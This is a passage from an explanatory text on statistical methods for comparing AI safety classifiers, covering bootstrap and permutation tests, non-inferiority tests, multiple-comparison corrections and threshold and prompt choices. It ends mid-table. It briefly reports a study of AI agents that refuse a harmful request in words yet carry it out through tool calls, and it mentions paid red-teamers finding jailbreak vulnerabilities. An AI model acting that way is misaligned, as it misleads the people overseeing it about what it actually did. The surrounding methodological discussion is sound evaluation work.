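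Researchers can compare two classifiers' F1 scores with a paired bootstrap. It works like the bootstrap for a single score, except that each resample keeps both classifiers' verdicts on an example together and gives the difference between their F1 scores. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the lead is significant at about the 5% level.

A permutation test gives a p-value more directly. For each example, the researcher swaps the two classifiers' verdicts with 50% probability, then recalculates the difference in F1. After several thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. If the examples come in clusters, both methods should resample or swap whole clusters. A researcher would have to program this step separately because the evalci functions compare averages of per-example scores, and F1 is not such an average.

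*OSGuard* (2026), which tests guardrail models for agents that operate computers, reports paired bootstrap intervals for differences in accuracy and macro-F1 (F1 averaged across classes). Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat GPT 5.1 by 16.6 ± 5.9 points of accuracy. GPT 5.1 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.1 ± 6.2 points of accuracy and 0.02 ± 0.06 in macro-F1, but both intervals include zero. Of the six pairs tested, only the three that include Gemini have a clear winner in accuracy, so ranking all four models by their scores alone would overstate what the test shows.

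### Variation between training runs

All these tests treat the classifiers as fixed. They can show that one trained classifier is better than another, but many papers claim that a training method or dataset is better. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so retraining with a different random seed produces a classifier with a somewhat different score.

Suppose each method's scores across repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The difference in score between one run of each method then has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, even on an infinitely large test set. Averaging five runs of each method reduces this to 0.5 points. These figures are invented, and the four reports on WildGuard, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard don't include repeated training runs from which to estimate real ones. Variation between runs matters less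 to an operator who will use the exact model that was tested.

Classifiers that write out their reasoning before a verdict can also give different answers to the same question. Miller recommends sampling several answers per question and averaging them. Setting the model's temperature (which controls the randomness of its output) to zero removes this variation, but Miller advises against doing so merely to reduce noise, because it can change the score being measured.

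### "No significant difference" and equality

A test that is too small will find no significant difference between almost any two classifiers. To support a claim that two classifiers are equally good, or that a filter does no harm, a developer has to show that any difference is smaller than some limit.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) announced a pair of classifiers that block jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons information. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. The full paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), gives a separate binomial interval for each system's refusal rate and does not describe a paired test.

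The increase in refusals was probably real. The paper's description suggests that the systems with and without classifiers handled the same conversations. Adding a filter to an unchanged model can create refusals but can't remove any, so if the model's own answers stayed the same, all 19 disagreements between the systems were added refusals, and p is about 0.000004. If the model wrote new answers for each system, some disagreements would come from chance changes in those answers, but the increase would still be significant unless the systems disagreed on more than about 80 conversations.

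The increase in refusals may also have been acceptably small, which a developer can check with a non-inferiority test. The developer chooses a margin in advance, the largest deterioration that users should have to accept, and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. If the 19 extra refusals all came from the classifiers, Wilson's interval for the increase runs from 0.24 to 0.59 percentage points. This would pass with a margin of one point but fail with a margin of 0.5, the limit that Sharma and colleagues used on one public set of conversations when they chose their thresholds.

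The sample-size formula also works here if δ is the distance between the expected difference and the margin. To show with 80% power that a true increase of 0.38 points is below the 0.5-point margin, Anthropic would have needed about 20,700 conversations.

An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two classifiers is within a chosen margin in either direction. The usual version runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −margin and +margin. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier running on ordinary processors matches one that needs much more computing power to within one point of F1. The test set has 5,924 prompts. If the two classifiers disagree on 5% of them, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy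 is about ±0.5 points. A measured accuracy gap of 0.3 points would then establish equivalence within one point, but a gap of 0.9 would not. Equivalence on one kind of prompt may not extend to others. On attacks from sources left out of its training data, the smaller classifier's F1 fell below 0.43.

For Anthropic's newer system, sampling error is probably not the main uncertainty. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of real traffic, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes as an 87% drop from the original system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not give the number of queries, but a month of traffic is presumably enough to estimate the rate precisely.

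However, the 87% drop comes from comparing the share of queries flagged in one period with the rise in refusals over 5,000 conversations in another, and the classifiers covered different topics. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own version of the older design on production traffic and found that it refused 0.073% of that traffic. The final system's refusal rate is about 32% lower than that, and two intermediate systems in the same table refused less than the final one.

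The paper's evidence on attacks is less precise. People paid to attack the systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design over 695,000 queries, and one in the final system over 198,000. The final system's rate is 3.7 times lower, but if both systems were equally vulnerable, at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities would still turn up in the final one about 15% of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats queries as independent when a single attacker may send thousands. The result is consistent with both a large improvement and none.

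### What an average over test sets measures

Artificial Analysis ranks classifiers by their average F1 on WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450). Each set counts for a third of the score, so an XSTest prompt has on average about 11 times the weight of a ToxicChat prompt.

The comparison has several strengths. Artificial Analysis ran every model itself on the same 7,232 prompts, so paired tests would be possible. It published every instruction it gave the models, and kept dataset names and hints about their categories out of those instructions. It used the same policies on all three sets. It also reports recall separately from the share of safe prompts that each model allowed, and presents the comparison as exploratory.

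NVIDIA was a partner in the comparison, which included at least four of its own models, some in several variants. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently. It ran NVIDIA's models with their built-in format or NVIDIA's own instructions, but ran several rivals with policies it wrote itself. This follows each developer's guidance for using its model, but it makes those rivals' scores depend more on Artificial Analysis's wording. For example, Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its policy for Google's ShieldGemma covers more than the model's four advertised categories.

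The article's text gives no confidence intervals or significance tests. Suppose a classifier scores 88 on WildGuardTest, 70 on ToxicChat and 90 on XSTest, with as many misses as false alarms on each. By a rough calculation, its intervals would be about ±1.7, ±3.8 and ±3.1 points, and the interval for its average would be about ±1.7. Although ToxicChat is large, it contributes the most uncertainty because only 362 of its prompts are toxic. Giving XSTest equal weight therefore reduces the average's precision less than its number of prompts suggests.

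The average is harder to interpret because it estimates how well a classifier would do on new prompts from these three sources, mixed in proportions that no real service is likely to have. An operator whose users resemble ToxicChat's would learn more from the ToxicChat column alone.

The interval also doesn't measure how the classifier would do on a fourth test set. To estimate that, we have to treat each test set as a single observation. WildGuard's leads over GPT-4 on the five public prompt sets in the WildGuard paper are 2.5, 1.6, 5.0, −0.5 and −1.1 points. The average is 1.5, and an ordinary t-interval runs from −1.5 to 4.5. This interval assumes that the five sets are a random sample of possible test sets, but researchers usually choose sets that are well known and available.

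Janez Demšar's 2006 paper *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* recommends rank-based methods because scores on different datasets may not be comparable and one unusual dataset can dominate an average. For two classifiers, it recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score differences by size and compares the ranks of one classifier's wins with those of its losses. The test gives p = 0.31 for WildGuard and GPT-4. Even if one classifier wins on every test set, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0625 with five test sets, or below 0.25 with three, as in the Artificial Analysis comparison.

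The Friedman test compares the average ranks of several classifiers, and the follow-up Nemenyi test gives the gap between two average ranks needed for statistical significance. Among six of the tools in the WildGuard paper's table, WildGuard has the best average rank (2.4), followed by GPT-4 (2.9), and OpenAI's moderation service has the worst (5.0). With only five test sets, the gap must be about 3.4 ranks, so even the difference between WildGuard and the moderation service is not statistically significant, although the moderation service's average F1 is 44 points lower.

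Ranks don't show the size of each lead, and neither do counts of first places. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh report that their method was best in 14 of 20 settings. Two of those 14 are ties, and another is a lead of 0.3 points on 817 questions, which counts as much as the method's nine-point lead in another setting.

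## What happens when one paper makes dozens of comparisons?

A 5% significance level limits the risk of a false finding in one test, but papers on safety classifiers report enough results for many tests. Rao and colleagues' main table allows 74 comparisons between WildGuard and a rival on a public test set, 30 from six rivals on five prompt sets and 44 from eleven rivals on four response sets. If WildGuard were exactly as good as every rival and a researcher tested all 74 differences, about four would be significant by chance.

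### How chance findings add up

The probability that ten independent tests all avoid a false finding is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the chance of at least one is 40%.

Tests in a results table are rarely independent, because the same classifiers and prompts appear in several of them. This usually lowers the risk of at least one false finding somewhat. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Six independent tests would produce at least one false finding 26% of the time. The six tests between these models did so 19% of the time, nearly four times the intended 5%.

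Picking the best of many candidates also inflates its score, even without a significance test. Suppose a team tries six equally good configurations of a classifier and measures each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of six draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 1.9 points better than it is. With 20 configurations, the inflation is 2.8 points. If the team tests every configuration on the same prompts, some of the error shifts all the scores equally and doesn't affect which is highest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation for six configurations falls to 1.3 points.

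Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks of language models, none of which tests safety classifiers. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of the tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then rescaled the results to the full number of tasks and estimated that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. To check the method, they picked the leaders on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

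On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 new records set there in 2025 beat the old record by less than that, so the typical gain was no larger than the error that comes from picking a winner. Those seven gains may still be real, because the old records were inflated too. Secret test data would not remove the error, which comes from the limited number of tasks.

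### Three corrections

Corrections for multiple comparisons limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a family of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of findings that are false. Limiting the family-wise error rate to 5% is stricter than limiting the false discovery rate to 5%, because even one false finding among 20 counts as a failure.

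Suppose a team compares its classifier with one rival on ten test sets and gets the p-values below. Each comes from a one-sided test of whether the new classifier is better. Seven are less than 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
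| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.150 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.380 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Findings** | 7 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The Bonferroni procedure divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the significance threshold for every p-value. This limits the family-wise error rate to 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other. Two findings remain significant after this correction.

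Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never produces fewer findings. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. The limits can rise because each accepted finding leaves fewer tests in which a false finding could still occur. Here the third p-value is within its limit and the fourth is not, so there are three findings.

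The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, provided that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. The researcher ranks the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its limit, which is 0.05 × i/10 for rank i. The largest p-value within its limit counts as a finding, and so do all smaller ones. Here that is the sixth, so there are six findings, including the fourth, even though it exceeds its own limit.

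Some papers report adjusted p-values and leave the threshold at 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of whether language models have consistent preferences, gives the formula for the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment. The adjusted value at a given rank is the smallest result of (number of tests × p-value / rank) at that rank or any later one. For the fourth p-value in the table, the smallest result is at rank 5, where 10 × 0.023 / 5 = 0.046.

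Confidence intervals also need correction if readers will rely on all of them at once. Arawjo compared eleven correction strategies in simulations and recommends the Šidák method for intervals based on fewer than 100 examples. Šidák differs very little from Bonferroni; for ten tests, its significance threshold is 0.0051 instead of 0.005.

### Which tests belong together?

All these limits depend on the size of the family, so researchers can weaken a correction by defining the family narrowly. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) fixes two possible families for a ranking before any p-values are examined. One contains only pairs of neighbours in the ranking, and the other contains all pairs. For the 14 classifiers that Harsh and colleagues ranked, those families would have 13 and 91 tests, with Bonferroni limits of 0.0038 and 0.0005.

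A sensible rule is to include in a family every test that could have supported the claim. WildGuard's training data covers 13 categories of harm. If a paper claimed an advantage in one of them after looking at all 13, the family would have 13 tests even if the paper reported only one. Ablations, which remove part of a system to see what it contributes, answer a different question from comparisons with rivals and can form their own family. Tests on separate tasks, such as detecting harm and detecting refusals, can also form separate families. But if a paper has three families, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding in the paper can reach 15%.

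On a leaderboard, the family of comparisons grows whenever someone adds a model or a result. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that controls the family-wise error rate through such updates. It ranks one model above another only when the evidence for an advantage is strong enough, and leaves other pairs unranked.

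A claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons if it requires every test to be significant. Suppose a paper says that its classifier beats all six rivals on a test set, and requires a significant result against each. If one rival is in fact just as good, the paper can wrongly make this claim only if the test against that rival gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding more rivals makes the claim harder to establish. A claim to beat *at least one* of the six does need a correction, because a false positive in any of the six tests could produce it.

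Rao and colleagues call WildGuard "state of the art" among open tools on all three tasks, but the phrase can mean several things, each with its own test. WildGuard has the best average of any open tool on the public prompt sets and on the public response sets, but it has the highest score on only three of those nine sets. It also trails MD-Judge on WildGuardTest's responses, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. The printed scores therefore support the claim if it means "best average" but not if it means "best on most test sets." Whether the leads exceed chance is a separate question.

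### Better on how many test sets?

Papers often count the test sets on which a tool comes first, as the Qwen Team does for Qwen3Guard. A count of only the statistically significant wins can still include false findings, and tends to include more of them as test sets are added. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) adapts a method for claiming that one tool is better on at least k of m test sets, with at most a 5% chance of overstating k.

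The method sorts the p-values and tests k = 1, then k = 2, and so on. In its simplest form, the p-value for "at least k" is

(m − k + 1) × p₍ₖ₎

where p₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest p-value. The ten invented p-values give 0.010 for k = 1, 0.036 for k = 2, 0.048 for k = 3 and 0.147 for k = 4. The team can claim an advantage on at least three of the ten sets. Holm's procedure also identifies three, and shows which ones.

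A second form, based on Fisher's method, combines all the p-values from the kth smallest to the largest. Its p-value for "at least k" is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 2(m − k + 1) degrees of freedom is at least −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms. In the example this is 0.030 for k = 6 and 0.12 for k = 7, so the team can claim at least six sets but can't say which six. The count can exceed the number of individually significant results. Dror and colleagues compared two programs for parsing sentences on seven kinds of text. Only two of the differences were significant, but four of the others had p-values between 0.08 and 0.10, and Fisher's form supports an advantage on at least five kinds of text.

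Fisher's form requires independent test sets. In a simulation with 100 pairs of equally good systems, where about two thirds of the tests were correlated, it falsely indicated an advantage 23% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the simpler form. The simpler form is therefore less risky for safety classifiers, because their test sets can overlap. SafeRLHF, for example, consists of replies to BeaverTails prompts.

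To show how often one tool is better than another, the tests must also be one-sided. Dror and colleagues list six languages in which a tool for labelling parts of speech differs significantly from its rival after Holm's correction, but the tool scored lower in three of them. The p-values apparently counted differences in either direction, so the list can't support a claim about how often the tool is better.

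### WildGuard's ablation table

Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard on four sources of data, then retrained it leaving out one source at a time. They call each source "essential" for high performance across tasks. The table shows how many points F1 changed when they removed each source. "WGT" is WildGuardTest, and "adv." marks results on only its jailbreak-style prompts. The public columns are averages, except the refusal column, which covers only XSTest-Resp.

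| Source removed | Prompt harm: public | WGT adv. | WGT all | Response harm: public | WGT adv. | WGT all | Refusal: public | WGT adv. | WGT all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic jailbreaks | −1.5 | −8.4 | −4.5 | −3.8 | −0.6 | −1.5 | **+1.3** | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Synthetic plain prompts | −2.5 | **+0.2** | **+0.9** | −1.1 | −1.5 | **+0.1** | −2.6 | −2.8 | −3.7 |
| Real users' prompts | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.5 | **+1.1** | **+1.1** | **+0.2** | −0.5 | 0.0 |
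| Annotator-written prompts | −1.3 | −1.0 | −2.1 | −6.0 | −2.0 | −0.7 | **+2.1** | −0.7 | −0.2 |

The score rises in 8 of the 36 cells, stays the same in one and falls in 27. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the 1,725 prompts in WildGuardTest allow a rough calculation. If two versions of WildGuard disagree on 10% of them, a difference must be about 1.5 points to be significant on its own, and about 2.4 points to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests. In the "WGT all" column for prompt harm, the 4.5-point drop without synthetic jailbreaks is well above both thresholds. The 2.1-point drop without annotator-written prompts is significant only before the correction, and the other two changes are not significant even then.

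This calculation leaves out the variation that retraining adds, and the row for real users' prompts gives some idea of how large it is. These prompts make up only 2% of the training items and include no responses, yet removing them raised both WildGuardTest scores for response harm by 1.1 points. Removing them may have helped indirectly, but retraining alone may change scores by about a point.

The real users' prompts do seem to help WildGuard classify other prompts from real users. Without them, its F1 on ToxicChat, which also comes from real users, fell by 10.3 points. That one set accounts for nearly all of the 2.2-point drop in the public average for prompt harm. The results also suggest that synthetic jailbreaks help WildGuard recognise jailbreaks, but they don't support calling either kind of data "essential" across tasks.

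The same table includes models trained for a single task. Rao and colleagues write that the combined model beats them on everything except refusals in XSTest-Resp. However, the single-task model also leads on the full set of WildGuardTest prompts, by 89.2 to 88.9. A gap of 0.3 points in either direction is not evidence that one model is better.

### Papers that correct

Correction typically removes a few findings and leaves the large ones. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction, and three remained significant after either Bonferroni or Holm. One of those three narrowly missed significance under another reasonable analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. Afrasyab applied Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg to 13 tests of a prompt meant to reduce overconfident medical answers, and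 12 were significant. The other test covered cases with complete information, and its uncorrected interval already included zero, so correction changed none of the 13 results.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether AI agents that refuse a harmful request in words still carry it out by calling software tools. They compared three versions of the instructions for each of six models, for a total of 18 planned comparisons. All 18 differences in the rate of forbidden tool calls were significant at the 5% level. Sixteen remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the threshold to 0.0028. The other two had p-values of 0.007 and 0.017. The paper reports its other tests uncorrected and labels them exploratory.

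The correction was sound, but the p-values were probably too small because Cartagena and Teixeira treated repeated runs of the same prompts as independent. They acknowledge that this makes the tests too lenient. Their main table has about 756 interactions for each model and version of the instructions, from 84 distinct prompts run nine times each.

They report that 13 of the 16 findings remain significant with one run per configuration, or about 84 interactions, but don't say which significance limit they used for this check. One of the 13 is a rise in safe behaviour by the model DeepSeek from 21% to 38%. With 84 interactions per condition, its p-value would be about 0.02, which is significant at 5% but not at the corrected limit. Correcting for the number of tests cannot fix p-values that were calculated as if there were more data than there really were.

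*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) tested whether a method for speeding up language models also weakens their refusals. The method applies to models that consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and saves time by running fewer experts for each piece of text. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses of seven models to 472 harmful requests, each presented in three ways. This gave 21 comparisons with the unmodified models, which the team analyzed using McNemar's test and Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. When the prompt told the model not to refuse, harmful responses rose by 18.4, 9.5 and 6.6 percentage points in three models, and all three increases remained statistically significant after the correction.

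The team discloses that it chose this family of tests after two of the seven models had already run. The results for the other five imply that those two were Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had the 18.4- and 6.6-point increases. Holm's procedure corrects for the number of tests in a family but not for choosing the family after seeing some of the results. With only the 15 later tests, the 9.5-point increase in the OLMoE model is still significant.

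A second experiment on 889 new requests provides better evidence, since the team fixed the analysis beforehand. Harmful responses rose by 21.4, 10.3 and 5.8 points in the same three models. The smallest effect, in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, still depends on how responses are judged. When two people labelled responses from the first experiment and counted only clearly harmful ones, that model's increase was 2.5 points (p = 0.088).

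### The case against correcting

Printing many scores can fairly be defended on the grounds that a results table only describes what happened, without implying that each difference is real, and that readers can choose the column that matters to them. This defence is weaker when an abstract picks out the largest differences or a table puts the winner in each column in bold, because these choices present some of the differences as findings.

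Correction also reduces statistical power. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates that Bonferroni over 40 comparisons requires about 2.11 times as many examples to keep the same power. For ten comparisons the factor is about 1.7, so a test that needed 2,000 prompts would need roughly 3,400. Many safety test sets are already too small, and a missed difference can matter as much as a false one if it leads an operator to keep a worse classifier. Still, correction mostly affects medium-sized gaps. In the paper's 40 comparisons, the data could not resolve any gap of two points or less even without correction, and all but one of the resolved gaps above five points remained resolved after correction. Researchers can also limit the loss of power by using Benjamini–Hochberg or planning fewer comparisons.

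Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that two things are almost never exactly equal, so researchers should worry about getting the direction of a difference wrong or exaggerating its size, not about finding a difference where none exists. One-sided tests partly answer this objection because they already address direction. Their null hypothesis is that the new classifier is no better, which can be true even if no two classifiers are ever exactly equal. Holm's procedure then limits the chance of claiming even one advantage that is really a disadvantage or a tie, but it does nothing about exaggerated sizes.

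Instead of stricter limits, Gelman and colleagues recommend a multilevel model, which treats the true effects in a family as draws from a common distribution. The model pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls hardest on the noisiest ones. If the spread of the true effects is τ, the adjusted estimate is

( estimate / SE² + average / τ² ) / ( 1 / SE² + 1 / τ² )

WildGuard's lead over GPT-4 averages 1.5 points across the five public prompt sets and is 5.0 points on Aegis. Aegis has only 359 prompts, so the standard error of that lead is about 1.7 points if the two tools disagree on 10% of the prompts. If true leads vary between test sets with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), shrinking the Aegis lead toward the average gives 3.0 points. A Bonferroni correction would leave the estimate at 5.0 points and widen its interval.

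Gelman and colleagues simulated eight schools with small differences in the effect of a coaching programme. Ordinary tests on all 28 pairs of schools found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. With a multilevel model, the figures were 5% and 89%. The model barely pulls the estimates together when true differences are large. In a comparison of mathematics scores between US states, it supported more claims than a false discovery rate correction.

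The method has two other uses in classifier tests. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a multilevel model to make scores more stable on tasks with few questions. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) applies the same idea to comparing many algorithms, although it says the issue of multiple comparisons in Bayesian tests is still unclear.

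However, a multilevel model protects only the effects it treats as draws from a common distribution. *Generics in science communication* (2026) omits any correction partly because its model includes such effects for participants and the conclusions they read. This stabilizes the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but does not by itself shrink the differences between the compared conditions toward one another. Mandujano Reyes also uses a mixed model, but treats the language models being compared as fixed effects and therefore still applies a Holm or Bonferroni correction to the differences between them.

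It must also be plausible that the true leads come from a common distribution. Five test sets are too few to estimate well how much true leads vary, and some sets, such as the Qwen Team's political set PolST, are clearly a different kind of test. A model that pooled Qwen3Guard's very large lead on PolST with its other leads would raise the estimates for unrelated test sets.

Gelman and colleagues themselves accept that a correction may be reasonable when true differences are close to zero and researchers can choose among many comparisons. Their example is a study reporting that very attractive parents have more daughters. They count 20 comparisons that its author could have made with the same data. A Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, so the reported p-value of about 0.015 is no longer significant. This correction depends on knowing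 which comparisons were available, but readers of a classifier paper usually can't tell how many configurations or test sets its authors tried.

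## Which choices can make a tool look better than it is?

A results table shows only the analysis its authors printed. They chose the test sets, the rival classifiers and their settings, the thresholds, the prompt wording, the definition of harm, the metric, and how to score outputs that contain no verdict. Most of these choices can change a score by more than the one or two points that often separate leading classifiers. Authors can have good reasons for all of them, so the freedom to choose is not evidence that anyone used it to make a tool look better.

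### Test sets and rivals

On the Qwen Team's seven English prompt sets, NVIDIA's NemoGuard averages an F1 of 82.9, and the largest Qwen3Guard model averages 86.2 when its "controversial" label counts as unsafe. A paper that used only ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis 2.0 would show NemoGuard ahead of Qwen3Guard on all three, by an average of 6.5 points. Few readers would find this selection odd, because all three sets are standard.

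*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of datasets for classifying measurements taken over time, demonstrates how selective reporting can make a worthless method look good. The method, invented for the demonstration, beat a standard baseline on all twenty datasets reported but did much worse on most of the others. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) argues that false reporting gets easier as the number of available datasets grows. Safety researchers have many to choose from, since Yu and colleagues found 210 safety benchmarks to review.

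A response classifier's score also depends on which chat model wrote the replies. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* groups a set of replies to jailbreaks by the model that wrote them. Aegis-Guard Defensive had an F1 of 31.2 on replies from Llama 2 and 89.3 on replies from Zephyr. The two groups contain only 69 and 33 replies. Llama 2 also probably gave fewer harmful replies, which lowers F1, so the gap overstates the difference in the classifier's ability.

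A comparison needs to specify the rival tools' settings as well as their names. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), a review, lists two relevant problems: comparing a new method with weak baselines, and tuning the favoured method more carefully than the others. A recent comparison shows that even an attempt to tune the rivals fairly can go wrong.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a classifier that gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100. The team tested it on 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses that people had graded on five levels of severity, so the same texts can be scored under a strict, moderate or loose definition of harm. They adapted competing open classifiers to each definition by choosing separate thresholds for them on validation data (labelled examples kept apart from the test set). This raised Llama Guard 3's average F1 on prompts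 from 53.0 to 59.1 but lowered WildGuard's average on responses from 73.0 to 65.3, almost entirely because its score under the moderate definition fell from 77.54 to 54.55.

WildGuard's F1 of 54.55 with the new threshold is exactly what a program would get by flagging every response, since 750 of the 2,000 responses are harmful under the moderate definition. The new threshold apparently made WildGuard flag everything, which looks like a fault in the set-up. FlexGuard's lead over WildGuard on responses is 15 points in the main table, which has the lower figures, and about 7 points in an appendix, which has the original ones.

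### Thresholds and calibration

FlexGuard's results give an idea of how much ordinary threshold tuning can raise scores. With default thresholds taken from its scoring rules, it averaged 80.3 on prompts and 78.7 on responses. Choosing thresholds on validation data raised those averages to 81.8 and 80.3, a gain of about 1.5 points each. Tuning on the test data would probably add more, but part of that gain would be due to chance.

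On public test sets, Ding and colleagues tuned FlexGuard's threshold wherever a validation set existed, but used the other classifiers' usual verdicts. On responses, they report an average of 88.32 for FlexGuard and 87.59 for Qwen3Guard with "controversial" counted as safe, a lead of 0.73 points. But FlexGuard's six scores average 87.62, so the lead is only 0.03 points. Tuning even one threshold could account for that entire lead.

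Giving every classifier the same threshold is not necessarily fair either. A score of 0.9 means the same thing for two classifiers only if both are calibrated, that is, if about 90% of the verdicts they give with 90% confidence are right. Liu and colleagues measured this for nine classifiers on 12 datasets. They sorted the verdicts into 15 groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

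Σ ( n_b / N ) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. An error of zero means perfect calibration. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, 14.4 points, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4. Both are above 10 points, which is usually considered poor. WildGuard's error ranged from 4.4 points on SimpleSafetyTests to 33.8 on OpenAI Moderation, so a confidence of 0.9 from WildGuard does not imply the same accuracy on every test set.

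Several classifiers, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Raising their threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would change few verdicts, but it could change many for a less confident tool. A threshold of 0.5 is not neutral either, because a tool can lean toward one verdict even when the prompt has no content. For a prompt consisting of a single space, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, while Aegis-Guard Defensive gave it 29.4%.

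A team can also choose to recalibrate the scores. Temperature scaling makes all scores more or less extreme but leaves verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. Contextual calibration can reverse verdicts because it divides each label's score by the score that label gets for an empty message. It cut Llama Guard 2's average calibration error on prompts from 22.9 to 20.0 points but raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1. Applying it to every tool would therefore still favor some tools over others.

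### Prompt wording and unreadable outputs

Most recent classifiers are language models that receive instructions along with the text they judge. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young tested five of them with seven instruction templates. Six templates came from developers of safety classifiers and one was a minimal generic version. Each classifier judged all 1,445 prompts with each template, which gave these accuracies:

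| Classifier | Own template | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 points |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 60.4% | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |

ShieldGemma ranks third of the five when each tool uses its own template, and last when all use the generic one. None of the five did best with its own template, so a developer's recommended wording is not always the most favourable. But the differences for Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian may be noise, since the same classifiers' accuracies in Young's main results differ from those in the "own template" column by up to 0.8 points.

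The results suggest that wording matters greatly for some tools and hardly at all for others, so a tester can't know in advance how much a single template will distort the ranking. Young suggests that tools with stable scores have learned what harm means and not just a prompt format. Five classifiers are too few to establish this, and Qwen3Guard, the most stable, lost the most accuracy on prompts newly written for the study.

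A classifier can also fail to give a verdict. In the template test, 13% to 21% of Nemotron's outputs were unreadable. The tester then has to count them as errors, leave them out, or treat them as "safe" or "unsafe".

Young's figures for another IBM model, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, allow a calculation of how much this matters. It caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and let through 12.5%, so the other 37.6% presumably produced no readable verdict. By the same reasoning, 8.6% of harmless prompts produced none. Sometimes the model had answered the user's request instead of judging it. The four ways to treat these outputs give very different results:

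| Unreadable outputs | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
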